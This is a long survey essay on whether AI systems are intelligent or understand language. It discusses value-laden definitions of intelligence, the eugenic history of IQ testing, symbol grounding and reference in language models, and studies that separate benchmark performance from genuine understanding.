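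Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that we could count the ability to judge goals as part of intelligence. A machine with that ability might question or resist its orders. They think the choice depends on whether we want completely subservient machines or ones that can help people decide what to pursue.

Those are different machines, but we could build either one whichever definition we used. An engineer who thinks of intelligence as purely instrumental can still build a machine that questions its orders, and call this good judgement instead of intelligence. Aristotle had separate words for cleverness and practical wisdom, and could praise one without the other. The definition matters more if it determines what researchers work on. Researchers who set out to build intelligence, and mean only cleverness by it, may put little effort into practical wisdom.

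### The history of intelligence testing

Critics also point to how people have used the idea of intelligence to justify power over others, a history that Cave (2020) traces in *The Problem with Intelligence*. In the *Politics*, Aristotle claimed that some people are born to rule and others to be ruled, depending on how much reason they have, and used this to defend slavery and the rule of men over women. European writers later used supposed differences in intellect to justify colonial conquest. Some tried to prove these differences by measuring skulls, but by the middle of the nineteenth century their attempts had failed because the evidence did not support them. In 1869, the English scientist Francis Galton tried to show that mental ability is inherited and determines success in life. He also invented the word "eugenics" for his programme of improving the human stock through selective breeding.

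In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet put together a series of short, varied tasks to find children who needed special education. He didn't design them to rank everyone else. Lewis Terman, a Stanford psychologist and eugenicist, published an expanded version in 1916 and predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". During the First World War, American psychologists tested the intelligence of 1.75 million army recruits. Carl Brigham, one of the psychologists, used the results in a 1923 book that ranked supposed races by intelligence. Cave says that Brigham's work contributed to racial segregation and to much stricter immigration laws. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless.

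Cave accepts that this history "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise", and he takes no position on whether general intelligence is real. Some of his examples show why researchers' motives don't settle whether their claims are true. The people who measured skulls wanted a particular answer, but the evidence went against them.

The history does show how much can depend on what people call a test. A teacher can use a low score to give a child extra help, and an official can use the same score to keep the child's family out of the country. The official's decision looks more reasonable if people say the test measures intelligence than if they say it measures speed and accuracy on short puzzles. The psychologist Edwin Boring observed in 1923 that intelligence, as psychologists measured it, was "what the tests test".

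### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane argues more generally that intelligence is an evaluative concept, like rationality. People who think unintelligently are still thinking, so calling someone intelligent is a judgement of how well they think. Scientists can study the capacities people use to think, but Crane doesn't believe that intelligence is a further thing whose hidden nature they could discover and then program into a computer.

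Crane notes that some people are poor at logic but very good at understanding others, and that we call this understanding intelligence too. He therefore describes psychologists' use of the word only for what IQ tests measure as "a narrow stipulation". He concludes that no single scale, running from a bacterium at the bottom to the philosopher David Chalmers at the top, could rank people, machines and animals. He rejects the idea of superintelligence for the same reason.

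An evaluative concept can still apply to something with a hidden nature. Calling scurvy a disease partly means that it is bad for people, but scurvy also has a cause, a lack of vitamin C, that took centuries to establish. Evaluations can also go on a single scale, as when gymnastics judges give marks that put the gymnasts in order.

Crane makes a better argument when he remarks that judgements of intelligence depend heavily on context. Gymnastics judges can rank routines because their sport has an agreed scoring code. We have no such code for comparing someone who comforts a grieving friend with someone who proves a theorem, or either of them with an ant that finds its way home across a desert. We could write one, but we would have to decide how much each ability should count, and we could not settle that by studying the abilities more closely.

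### Health, inflation and mixed claims

A measurement can depend on a value judgement without being a matter of opinion. To measure inflation, economists have to decide whose shopping to follow. A pensioner who spends much of her income on heating may face a higher rate than a student who spends much of his on rent. Once economists have chosen a basket of goods, changes in its prices determine the measured rate, whatever the economists want it to be.

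In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls a scientific claim mixed if it is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement, whether moral, political, aesthetic or prudential (about what is good for a person). One example is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. To test it, psychologists have to decide whether well-being is a balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, satisfaction with one's life or good functioning, and then find out how commuters are doing. Mixed claims are also common in research on health and unemployment. "More computing power makes language models more intelligent" is a mixed claim if "intelligent" is a thick concept.

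The definition does limit what researchers can find. Alexandrova notes that a measure based only on pleasant emotions could never show that a tortured artist's life is going well. Similarly, a test with no physical tasks could never show that a robot was an excellent nurse.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that scientists could use such concepts without endorsing the values in them. In the case of commuting, they would say that if well-being is satisfaction with life, long commutes are associated with less of it. Someone who defines well-being differently can accept that finding. Alexandrova replies that scientists still have to choose a definition, and that similar choices arise throughout a study. To measure how well children are doing, for example, psychologists may have to distinguish healthy from unhealthy parental involvement. She also thinks that what scientists learn can improve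 their value judgements. Psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to a child's well-being partly because they knew what growing up in an institution does to orphans.

Peters (2020) defends Nagel's approach in *Values in science*. Peters argues that a scientist may choose a definition simply because nobody has studied it yet, and that a scientist who learns something about what is good for children can report it to whoever sets the standard. Peters adds that conditional claims make it less likely that scientists will overlook their own value judgements or impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, both of which worry Alexandrova.

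Peters's approach works well for interpreting test results. If intelligence is efficiency at learning unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show a large improvement over earlier models, and someone who rejects that definition can still accept this conditional finding. But a government that wants to regulate AGI must choose a legal definition, and a conditional statement doesn't avoid that choice. Alexandrova recommends that scientists uncover the value judgements in their methods and consult the relevant parties, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people AI will affect to have a say in its developers' goals.

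Another reply is that a definition can have an evaluative name and purely descriptive conditions. Subasioglu and Subasioglu say this about their own definition of "True Intelligence", which is based mainly on five features of how a system is organised. They admit that the name implies that other systems are not truly intelligent. But whether, for instance, a system can revise a single body of knowledge without retraining doesn't depend on whether anyone approves of it. "Premium" petrol is similar. The name is a form of praise, but a laboratory can measure the petrol's octane rating, and a driver can accept the result while doubting that the petrol is any better for her car. Subasioglu and Subasioglu can fairly claim that their five conditions are descriptive, but they still chose to call those features true intelligence, and they present the definition as a stipulation.

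### Two test designers

Suppose Ruth and Daniel each design a test of general intelligence with two parts, care work and mathematics. Machine A scores 90 out of 100 for mathematics and 40 for care. Machine B scores 60 for mathematics and 80 for care. Ruth gives care 70% of the weight, so B wins by 74 to 55. Daniel gives it 20%, so A wins by 80 to 64.

Ruth and Daniel can agree on a good deal. If care has weight w and mathematics has weight 1 − w, A's total is 90 − 50w and B's is 60 + 20w, so B wins whenever w is more than 3/7, or about 43%. Neither has to give up any values to accept this. Some rankings don't depend on the weights. A third machine that scored 50 for mathematics and 35 for care would come last on both tests, because A and B beat it on both parts. Ruth and Daniel would probably also agree that a hospital should choose B for its dementia ward.

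Their disagreement about the weights may partly be about facts. Daniel may favour mathematics because he thinks a machine that is good at it will quickly learn anything else, including care. They could test this by training both machines in care work and seeing whether A improves faster. Or they may disagree only about the word "intelligence". Daniel may admire good nurses more than good mathematicians and still not call what nurses do intelligence. In that case, they could report the two scores separately and drop the total. But if Ruth thinks developers should put care first and Daniel thinks they should put mathematics first, they disagree about what is worth building, and relabelling the scores won't settle that.

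They may also disagree about the care scores. Suppose one test case is Mrs Hale, who wants to go home and refuses to have her foot amputated, and a machine talks her into the operation. Daniel gives it a high mark because she will probably live. Ruth gives it a low one because Mrs Hale understood the risk and had already made up her mind. They wouldn't have this trouble marking a proof, because its validity doesn't depend on who checks it. They can agree on what the machine told Mrs Hale and on the mark it would get under each scheme, but to use a single scheme they have to decide how much her wish to go home should count.

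## Can a language model mean anything by its words?

Ruth and Daniel couldn't agree on how to mark what a machine told Mrs Hale, but both assumed it had told her something. Some philosophers and computer scientists deny this. They think a language model produces strings of letters that people find meaningful, but that the model isn't talking about Mrs Hale, just as a photocopier isn't when it copies her notes. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

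### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument against machine understanding is the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese characters. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the book prescribes and passes them back. To the people outside, the sheets they pass in are questions and the ones they get back are answers as good as a native speaker's. But Searle doesn't understand a word of them. A computer running the same rules as a program would do only what he does, so he concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

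Searle later restated the argument as three premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that programs are purely formal, because they tell a machine what to do with symbols based only on the symbols' shapes. The second is that minds have contents, as when a thought is about rain. The third is that handling symbols by their shapes is not enough to give them contents, and he uses the room to support this. He concludes that running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

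Many critics answered that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the paper, might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. A person understands English, after all, though no single brain cell does. Searle replied that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

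In this reply, Searle assumes that any understanding inside his head must be his own. If the memorised rules amounted to a second mind that knew only Chinese, we couldn't detect it by asking Searle in English whether he understood. A second mind is a strange idea, but the thought experiment is already strange, since it requires a man to memorise a program that can hold a conversation on any subject.

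Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot, with a camera to see rice and an arm to pick it up. Searle pointed out that these critics had conceded that handling symbols was not enough by itself. He also answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. The man inside could match them by shape as before, without knowing that they came from a camera or that his replies moved an arm. But this answer considers only what the man can tell. If words are about things partly because of causes outside the speaker's head, the robot's words may be about rice even if the man cannot tell that they are.

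### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a narrower problem than Searle's, which he called the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that Searle was concerned with understanding, whereas Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything without a person to interpret them. Suppose someone who knew no language tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. She could look up one string of shapes and find another, but she would never get from the shapes to the things they stand for.

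He thought it could be solved by connecting some of a machine's symbols to its senses, through images that preserve something of an object's shape and detectors for the features that, say, all horses share. Other symbols could then build on these. *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT about grounding, says that language models have no such connection, and suggests that some of their apparent depth comes from constraints built into human language on a large scale.

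Coelho Mollo and Millière object that Harnad's solution only connects one representation to another. An image of a horse inside a machine is still a representation, and we need to know what makes it an image of a horse. The obvious answer is that horses caused it, but then the causal connection is what makes it about horses, and a machine might have such a connection without senses.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the problem its best-known modern form in a 2020 thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, and a very intelligent octopus taps it. The octopus knows no English but is so good at statistics that it learns to predict the replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in one speaker's place. It has never seen a coconut, for example, and couldn't pick one out from a row of objects. Bender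 and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. The octopus has access only to the expressions, as does a language model during training on text. They conclude that neither can learn meaning from the expressions alone. Bender and other colleagues later called language models "stochastic parrots".

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would be found out, for example when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult and it had no sensible reply. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version of the story the islanders may never notice the change. This counts against the prediction, but not against the claim that the octopus means nothing. If the octopus can answer everything and still means nothing, capability and meaning are more separate than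 Bender and Koller supposed.

### Reference through other people

The octopus can't work out what the islanders' words stand for, but perhaps a speaker's words can stand for things without the speaker working out what they are. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student, texts the same words. Gödel proved this, but Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it contained the mistake. Luke has still said something false about Peano, while the ants haven't said anything about anyone.

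The difference comes from the history of the name, which connects Luke to Peano. People used the name for Peano, others picked it up from them, and it eventually reached the person who wrote the sentence that Luke read. Luke's beliefs don't explain the difference, because the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this view, called externalism, in the 1970s.

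A language model trained on the same sentence is at the end of the same chain. If Luke can refer to Peano without any experience of him, the model's lack of experience can't be what prevents its words from referring. The hospital assistant's case is simpler, because the doctor has met Mrs Hale and types her name, and the assistant repeats it.

But a photocopy of the doctor's notes also refers to Mrs Hale, and nobody thinks the photocopier means anything by her name. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything, and they argue only about the words. They don't claim that their argument is decisive. They think the words refer if the model belongs to a community of speakers whose use of a name goes back to the person named, and they admit that it is hard to say whether it belongs to one.

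Belonging may require a speaker to intend, at least implicitly, to use a name as others use it. A more demanding requirement, that the speaker intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, can't be right, because then Luke would have referred to Gödel. Small children meet the modest requirement, though they couldn't explain it, and ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model can meet it.

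They end with the example of Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages he composes with his brainwaves. In time he writes things like "Get me out of here!" They think most people would accept that Izzy had joined our speech community and could refer to Peano as well as Luke can. The example shows that isolation from the world need not prevent reference. But we readily believe that Izzy intends something by his words because he is a human being who wants to get out, and people dispute whether a language model intends anything by its words.

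### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject an earlier step of the octopus argument, because they don't think most words get their meaning from reference. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful, though no such machine could exist. We know what postage stamps are, but no list of their physical features would cover every possible one. Some stamps are just barcodes, and we can imagine a country that made its stamps of glass. Stamps are, roughly, things people pay for and attach to letters to have the letters delivered. According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" consists largely in such relations to other concepts. Similarly, most people who know that force equals mass times acceleration couldn't say what mass ultimately is, but they know how the three are related.

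Text can teach these relations because people used their concepts in writing it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They think we can't tell what a model means from its design or training data, and that we have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. They cite evidence that a model trained only on text recovers much of the structure of colour space. On their view, the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks other parts, including what coconuts look like. Similarly, people who didn't yet know that water was H₂O had only part of the meaning of "water".

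The best-known objection also uses water. Putnam imagined a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers was a different substance, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people there would have said the same things about "water" as people here, and drawn the same conclusions from them. But their word referred to XYZ and ours to H₂O, even though both words played the same role, so a word's role can't always determine what it refers to.

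Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they treat reference as one aspect of a concept's role, which matters for some words and not for others. It may hardly matter for "justice", but it matters a great deal for "Mrs Hale", since another hospital could have a patient with the same name, age and illness. The relations between words might be the same for both women, but the doctor would be asking about only one of them.

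The relations between direction words don't determine which side is left, but a few examples may be enough to settle it. Left is the opposite of right, and someone who turns left twice ends up facing backwards, but both statements remain true if we swap "left" and "right". In *Mapping language models to grounded conceptual spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick drew small grids out of text characters and showed language models which position counted as "left". They then tested the models on related words, such as "right", in similar grids. They ran a similar test for colours, written as amounts of red, green and blue. The smaller models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, got several words right without having seen examples of them.

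Piantadosi and Hill interpret this result as a sign that the model already had the right relations and needed only a few examples to match them to the grid or the colour numbers. That seems right, but the grids and numbers were also text, so the experiment didn't connect the model to any real object.

### States that track the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière focus on a model's internal states. They found that researchers used "grounding" for five different things: a representation's connection to the world, to the senses, to other words, to what another speaker takes it to mean, and to a store of facts. Only a connection to the world, which they call referential grounding, solves Harnad's problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that this is the relevant kind but thinks the problem is still unsolved.

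In a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière set out two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes. Evolution, learning or training must also have preserved the state because carrying that information helped the system to persist or reproduce. This second condition gives the state a function, which it can fail to perform. For example, a smoke alarm is there to detect fires, so it is mistaken when burnt toast sets it off. Smoke also carries information about fire, but it is never mistaken because it has no such function.

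They think language models can meet both conditions. People write about the world they live in, so text carries information about it. Developers then train models to give accurate answers, and accuracy depends on the facts. Suppose the hospital assistant has an internal state that becomes active when a patient's notes describe gangrene, and that training strengthened this state because it led to correct diagnoses. On this account, the state is about gangrene, even though the assistant has never seen any.

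Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Some models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game have internal states that correspond to the positions of the pieces, and these states affect the models' predictions. The game's rules determine which predictions are right.

In other cases, it is harder to say what training has selected for. People who rate a model's answers reward the ones they believe, which may not be the true ones. If all the raters wrongly thought a drug was safe, training would favour a state that tracked their opinion. A program that runs a model's code to see if it works doesn't have this problem, so the case for reference may be stronger in programming than in medicine.

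The conditions may also be too easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who commented on the post, points out that engineers select the internal states of even a simple controller, such as the one that keeps an oven at a steady temperature, because those states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that an oven controller represents temperature, since they say a system can have states with content but no mind or understanding. A language model could then satisfy their account without meaning anything in the sense that interested Searle.

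Their account also explains why adding a camera or a robot arm may not help. A model that receives images may learn only about patterns of pixels, and a model that passes commands to a separate robot controller learns nothing from the robot's movements. Some newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, instead learn from images, language and records of movement together. If a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, training can preserve an internal state because that state helps the robot get the cup there. Such a state would depend on cups much more directly than one learned from text about them.

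### Starting from ordinary conversations

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) no longer think we should begin with a theory of how words connect to things. We are far more certain that people can use "Paris" to talk about Paris than we are of any such theory, and they think we should treat ChatGPT the same way. They regard it as a simple observation that ChatGPT understands and answers the question when someone asks it for the capital of France, and they think a theory of reference has to explain this.

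They then argue from one mental feature to the next. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and knowing something involves believing it. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", though they deliberately say nothing about whether it is conscious.

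Cappelen and Dever dismiss the octopus and Chinese Room thought experiments as evidence. They see no reason why some readers' reactions to an odd story should outweigh judgements that hundreds of millions of people have formed through real conversations. They also think it absurd to require that speakers be able to pick out what their words refer to, since many people who talk about Gödel couldn't pick him out. And they consider it a fallacy to say that ChatGPT is "just" a text predictor, since a Van Gogh is pigment in oil and still a work of art.

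The weakest part of Cappelen and Dever's argument is its starting observation. Searle would expect the same conversations, since the people outside his Chinese room also believe that they are talking to someone who understands Chinese. People can also credit a program with too much understanding. In the 1960s, some users confided in ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their own statements into questions. Cappelen and Dever can reply that people have used ChatGPT for far longer and for much harder tasks, and that we also rely on conversation to judge whether other people understand. But we know that other people have brains like ours and learned to speak much as we did, and we can't say either of ChatGPT.

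The later steps are also open to question. A pocket calculator reliably answers many arithmetic questions correctly, but few people would say that it knows or believes anything. Cappelen and Dever treat their steps as reasonable inferences that strong contrary evidence could overturn, so they could make an exception for calculators. They would then need to explain why ChatGPT isn't another exception, which seems hard to do without the kind of theory they wanted to avoid. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) objects that Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT means what it says but don't explore what its communicative intentions could be.

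### What text teaches about smell, touch and movement

Experiments can't directly show whether a model means anything, but they can show what it fails to learn from text. Pavlick argues in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* that if text-only models and models with a connection to the world have the same representations, there is little basis for claiming that the connection matters.

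Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four language models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's. The ratings covered 18 features: six senses (including the sense of what is going on inside one's body), five kinds of movement, and seven others, such as emotional tone and size. People had rated, for example, how exciting a flower is, how much they experience it by smelling and how much they experience it by moving their torso. The human ratings came from two earlier studies, one with 829 participants and one with 3,500. The researchers gave each model the same instructions and ran it four times.

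People who rate the same words don't agree perfectly, so the researchers used agreement between people as the standard. The table shows how many features gave no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Trained on images | Other features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
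| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every model did worse on the senses than on the other features. Xu and colleagues also compared the models with people on how close the words were to one another. Pasta, for instance, is closer to noodles than to roses, even though pasta and roses both have a strong smell. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 matched people only slightly less well for the senses than for the other features, but much less well for movement. The two Google models matched people much less well for both.

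In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) report that the models trained on images did better on visual features, particularly how concrete a word is and how easily it brings an image to mind. Images may well have helped, but GPT-4 was also newer than GPT-3.5 and better at many other things. Images also can't explain all of GPT-4's results, because it met the human standard for four of the six senses, at least three of which were not sight. Gemini was also trained on images but didn't meet the standard for any of the senses.

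All four models are now several generations old, and a later experiment makes their failures harder to interpret. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on human ratings of how words relate to the senses and to movement. They measured how closely the arrangement of words in the model's ratings matched the arrangement in people's, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. For English words, the match rose from 0.19 to 0.72, or to 0.58 when the training used Dutch ratings. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also improved the match for movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. Training on questions and answers about the senses helped much less.

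The extra training consisted of words and numbers, and gave the model no experience of smelling or moving. If a rating test measures how well a model grasps what a rose smells like, then more text was enough to improve its grasp. If the test measures only knowledge of how people fill in questionnaires, then low scores on the earlier test show only that the models lacked that knowledge. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary text leaves out some of what people associate with words, and that people can supply much of it in writing. They don't show that a model must smell a rose to talk about one. Xu and colleagues mention research in which people born with limited vision responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do.

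### Elms and beeches

Suppose a man who can't tell an elm from a beech points at an elm and says, "That's a beech." He is wrong, and he can be wrong only because "beech" refers to beeches even when he says it. Putnam used such cases to argue that speakers rely on one another. The man uses "beech" for whatever tree the experts call a beech, so he can order a beech hedge from a nursery and complain if it sends something else, without ever learning what distinguishes the two trees.

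Reference is therefore a weaker requirement than understanding. A botanist and this man both refer to beeches, but only the botanist can recognise a new one or explain why it is dying. A language model whose words refer to beeches may understand them no better than he does, or much better. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain by showing that a model's words refer if this isn't evidence that it understands language. One answer is that its statements can then be true or false. If "Mrs Hale" refers to the woman in the bed, the assistant's statement that she understands the consequences of refusing is right or wrong about her, and the doctor can check it.

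The man with the hedge knows that beeches are trees, that other people know more about them than he does, and that words stand for things. His example shows that someone can refer to beeches without understanding beeches, but not that something with no understanding at all could refer to them. If referring requires even an implicit intention to use words as others do, a language model would need that intention. It wouldn't need to know what gangrene does to a foot, or how refusing an operation differs from being afraid of it.

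## Does good performance show understanding?

To find out whether someone understands what a beech is, we can ask him to sort some leaves. If he sorts them correctly, including leaves from trees he has never seen, we conclude that he understands. Teachers, examiners and employers rely on this kind of inference. Whether it also works for machines depends on what besides understanding could produce the same answers.

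### A table of every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test without doing any thinking. An interrogator can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagined a team listing every conversation in which the machine's replies make sense. The machine contains only this list and a way to search it. Each time the interrogator types a message, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends back the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as the team could make them, but Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster.

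If such a machine is possible even in principle, intelligence depends on more than a system's behavior. Two systems could give the same answers, and only one might be intelligent, because of how it produced them. Legg and Hutter avoid this conclusion by counting a huge table of good answers as intelligent, which most people find hard to believe.

Behaviour may still be good evidence of intelligence, despite the table. A film set may contain house fronts with nothing behind them, so a front alone doesn't make something a house. But someone on an ordinary street can still infer from the fronts that there are houses behind them. That inference is less reliable where fakes are more common.

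In 2026, the philosopher Tim Maudlin used the table to argue against a commentary in *Nature* which claimed that AGI already exists. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he argues that we call other people intelligent because we have good reason to think they are doing something similar to what we do. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but she should look harder if she knows that someone has been making convincing imitations. Similarly, a good answer from an unaided human is strong evidence of intelligence, but the same answer is weaker evidence when it comes from a machine built to produce good answers.

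A common objection to Block's table is that nobody could build it. If an interrogator could choose among 1,000 sensible messages at each turn, a 30-turn conversation could go 10^90 ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin rightly answers that this is irrelevant, because the table was only meant to show that an unintelligent system could behave intelligently. He adds that language models prove such a system can fit inside the universe, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which his opponents deny.

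The size of the table does matter when we ask how an actual machine works. A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have about 80 billion billion entries. A calculator has no room for them, so if it multiplies such numbers correctly, it must be using a method. Similarly, a language model of limited size that reliably answers new questions can't have stored every answer, so it must be using something the questions have in common. That rules out Block's table, but it doesn't show whether the model's method amounts to understanding.

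### The horse that could count

In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans became famous in Germany for answering sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse was watching for small movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number. He hadn't memorised any answers, and his method worked on new sums, but he wasn't doing arithmetic.

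In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell treats the horse Hans as a cautionary tale for AI. She thinks researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and should adapt those psychologists use to study babies and animals. Pfungst tested Hans by changing something that wouldn't matter to a horse that could count, then seeing whether it mattered to Hans.

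In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, an interview with Riley (2026), Mitchell says that dealing with novelty takes analogies and "world models", and she doubts that language models have that capacity yet. A world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world works, which a system can use to predict what would happen if things were different. She is agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body.

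### Defining a concept and using it

If a student correctly defines a haiku as a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables, we expect her to recognise one. If she thought the middle line had eight syllables, the mistake would show up in her definition as well as in her poems. People misunderstand concepts in fairly few ways, and examiners choose questions that expose those misunderstandings.

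Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make this idea precise. They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every possible example as correct or incorrect. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a human could answer correctly only by interpreting the concept correctly. A language model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no human would, so it could answer all the keystone questions correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

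"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. On the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the time at producing examples, and about as often at editing them. When judging whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong just over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

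A model might have a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept. To test for this, the researchers asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to judge what they had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, while o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, did so in fewer than 2%.

A harder version of the test gave a different result. The researchers had each model write new questions about a concept, answer them, and mark both its own answers and some deliberately flawed ones. o3-mini's marks were wrong about a third of the time. Claude 3.5 correctly worked out that two people were third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong. The researchers count every such disagreement as a misunderstanding, because either the answer or the mark must be wrong. But a disagreement may also be a slip, like a student's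 miscounting the generations in a family tree she understands.

Mancoridis and colleagues judged that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they didn't give people the same tasks. Their judgment is convincing when the mistake is a poem that doesn't rhyme, but less so when it is misjudging whether a stranger's Reddit post shows a psychological bias, which was another of their tasks. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably miss some examples of it.

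The models are also old. The newest came out in early 2025, so we can't infer from their failure rates how often a current model would fail. Even then, learning to reason at length didn't eliminate the failures. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among the original seven, was wrong on 39% of the questions that asked for an example and 52% of those that asked for an edit.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

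The puzzles in ARC-AGI allow a similar check, because a solver can state the rule it used as well as give an answer. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues gave three reasoning models puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles about concepts such as "inside and outside", and asked for both the finished grid and the rule. They then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples through another pattern, and those that didn't fit the examples.

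In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom shapes, and one person gave exactly that rule. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. The numbers were arbitrary labels. This rule fitted all the examples but failed on the new grid.

The table shows the results when the models could also write and run computer code. The first two columns of figures are for grids that the models received as rows of numbers, and the last two are for the same grids presented as images.

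| Model | Correct grids (numbers) | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids (images) | Intended rules (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People solved 73% of the puzzles, and only about 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. OpenAI's o3 therefore scored slightly higher than people but found the intended concept less often. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. People saw images, and they might have used number tricks too if they had seen numbers. A model's stated rule may not be the one it used, but the stated rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

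The scores for images, by contrast, understate how often the models identified the intended rule, because all three stated it more often than they produced the right grid. One reason is that they often misread the size of the grid.

Beger and colleagues also ran a small test on a later model, GPT-5.2, replacing the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?". The change shouldn't matter to someone who understands that the symbols stand for colours. The model's score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another, and the team concludes that it had adapted too closely to the digits. But it still solved about two-thirds of the puzzles without them, so familiarity with the digits can't explain most of its success.

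In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,600 new puzzles. Each puzzle had ten test grids, so that a shortcut was more likely to fail on at least one. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, with scores ranging from 83% on puzzles about finding the centre to 33% on puzzles about counting. But every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

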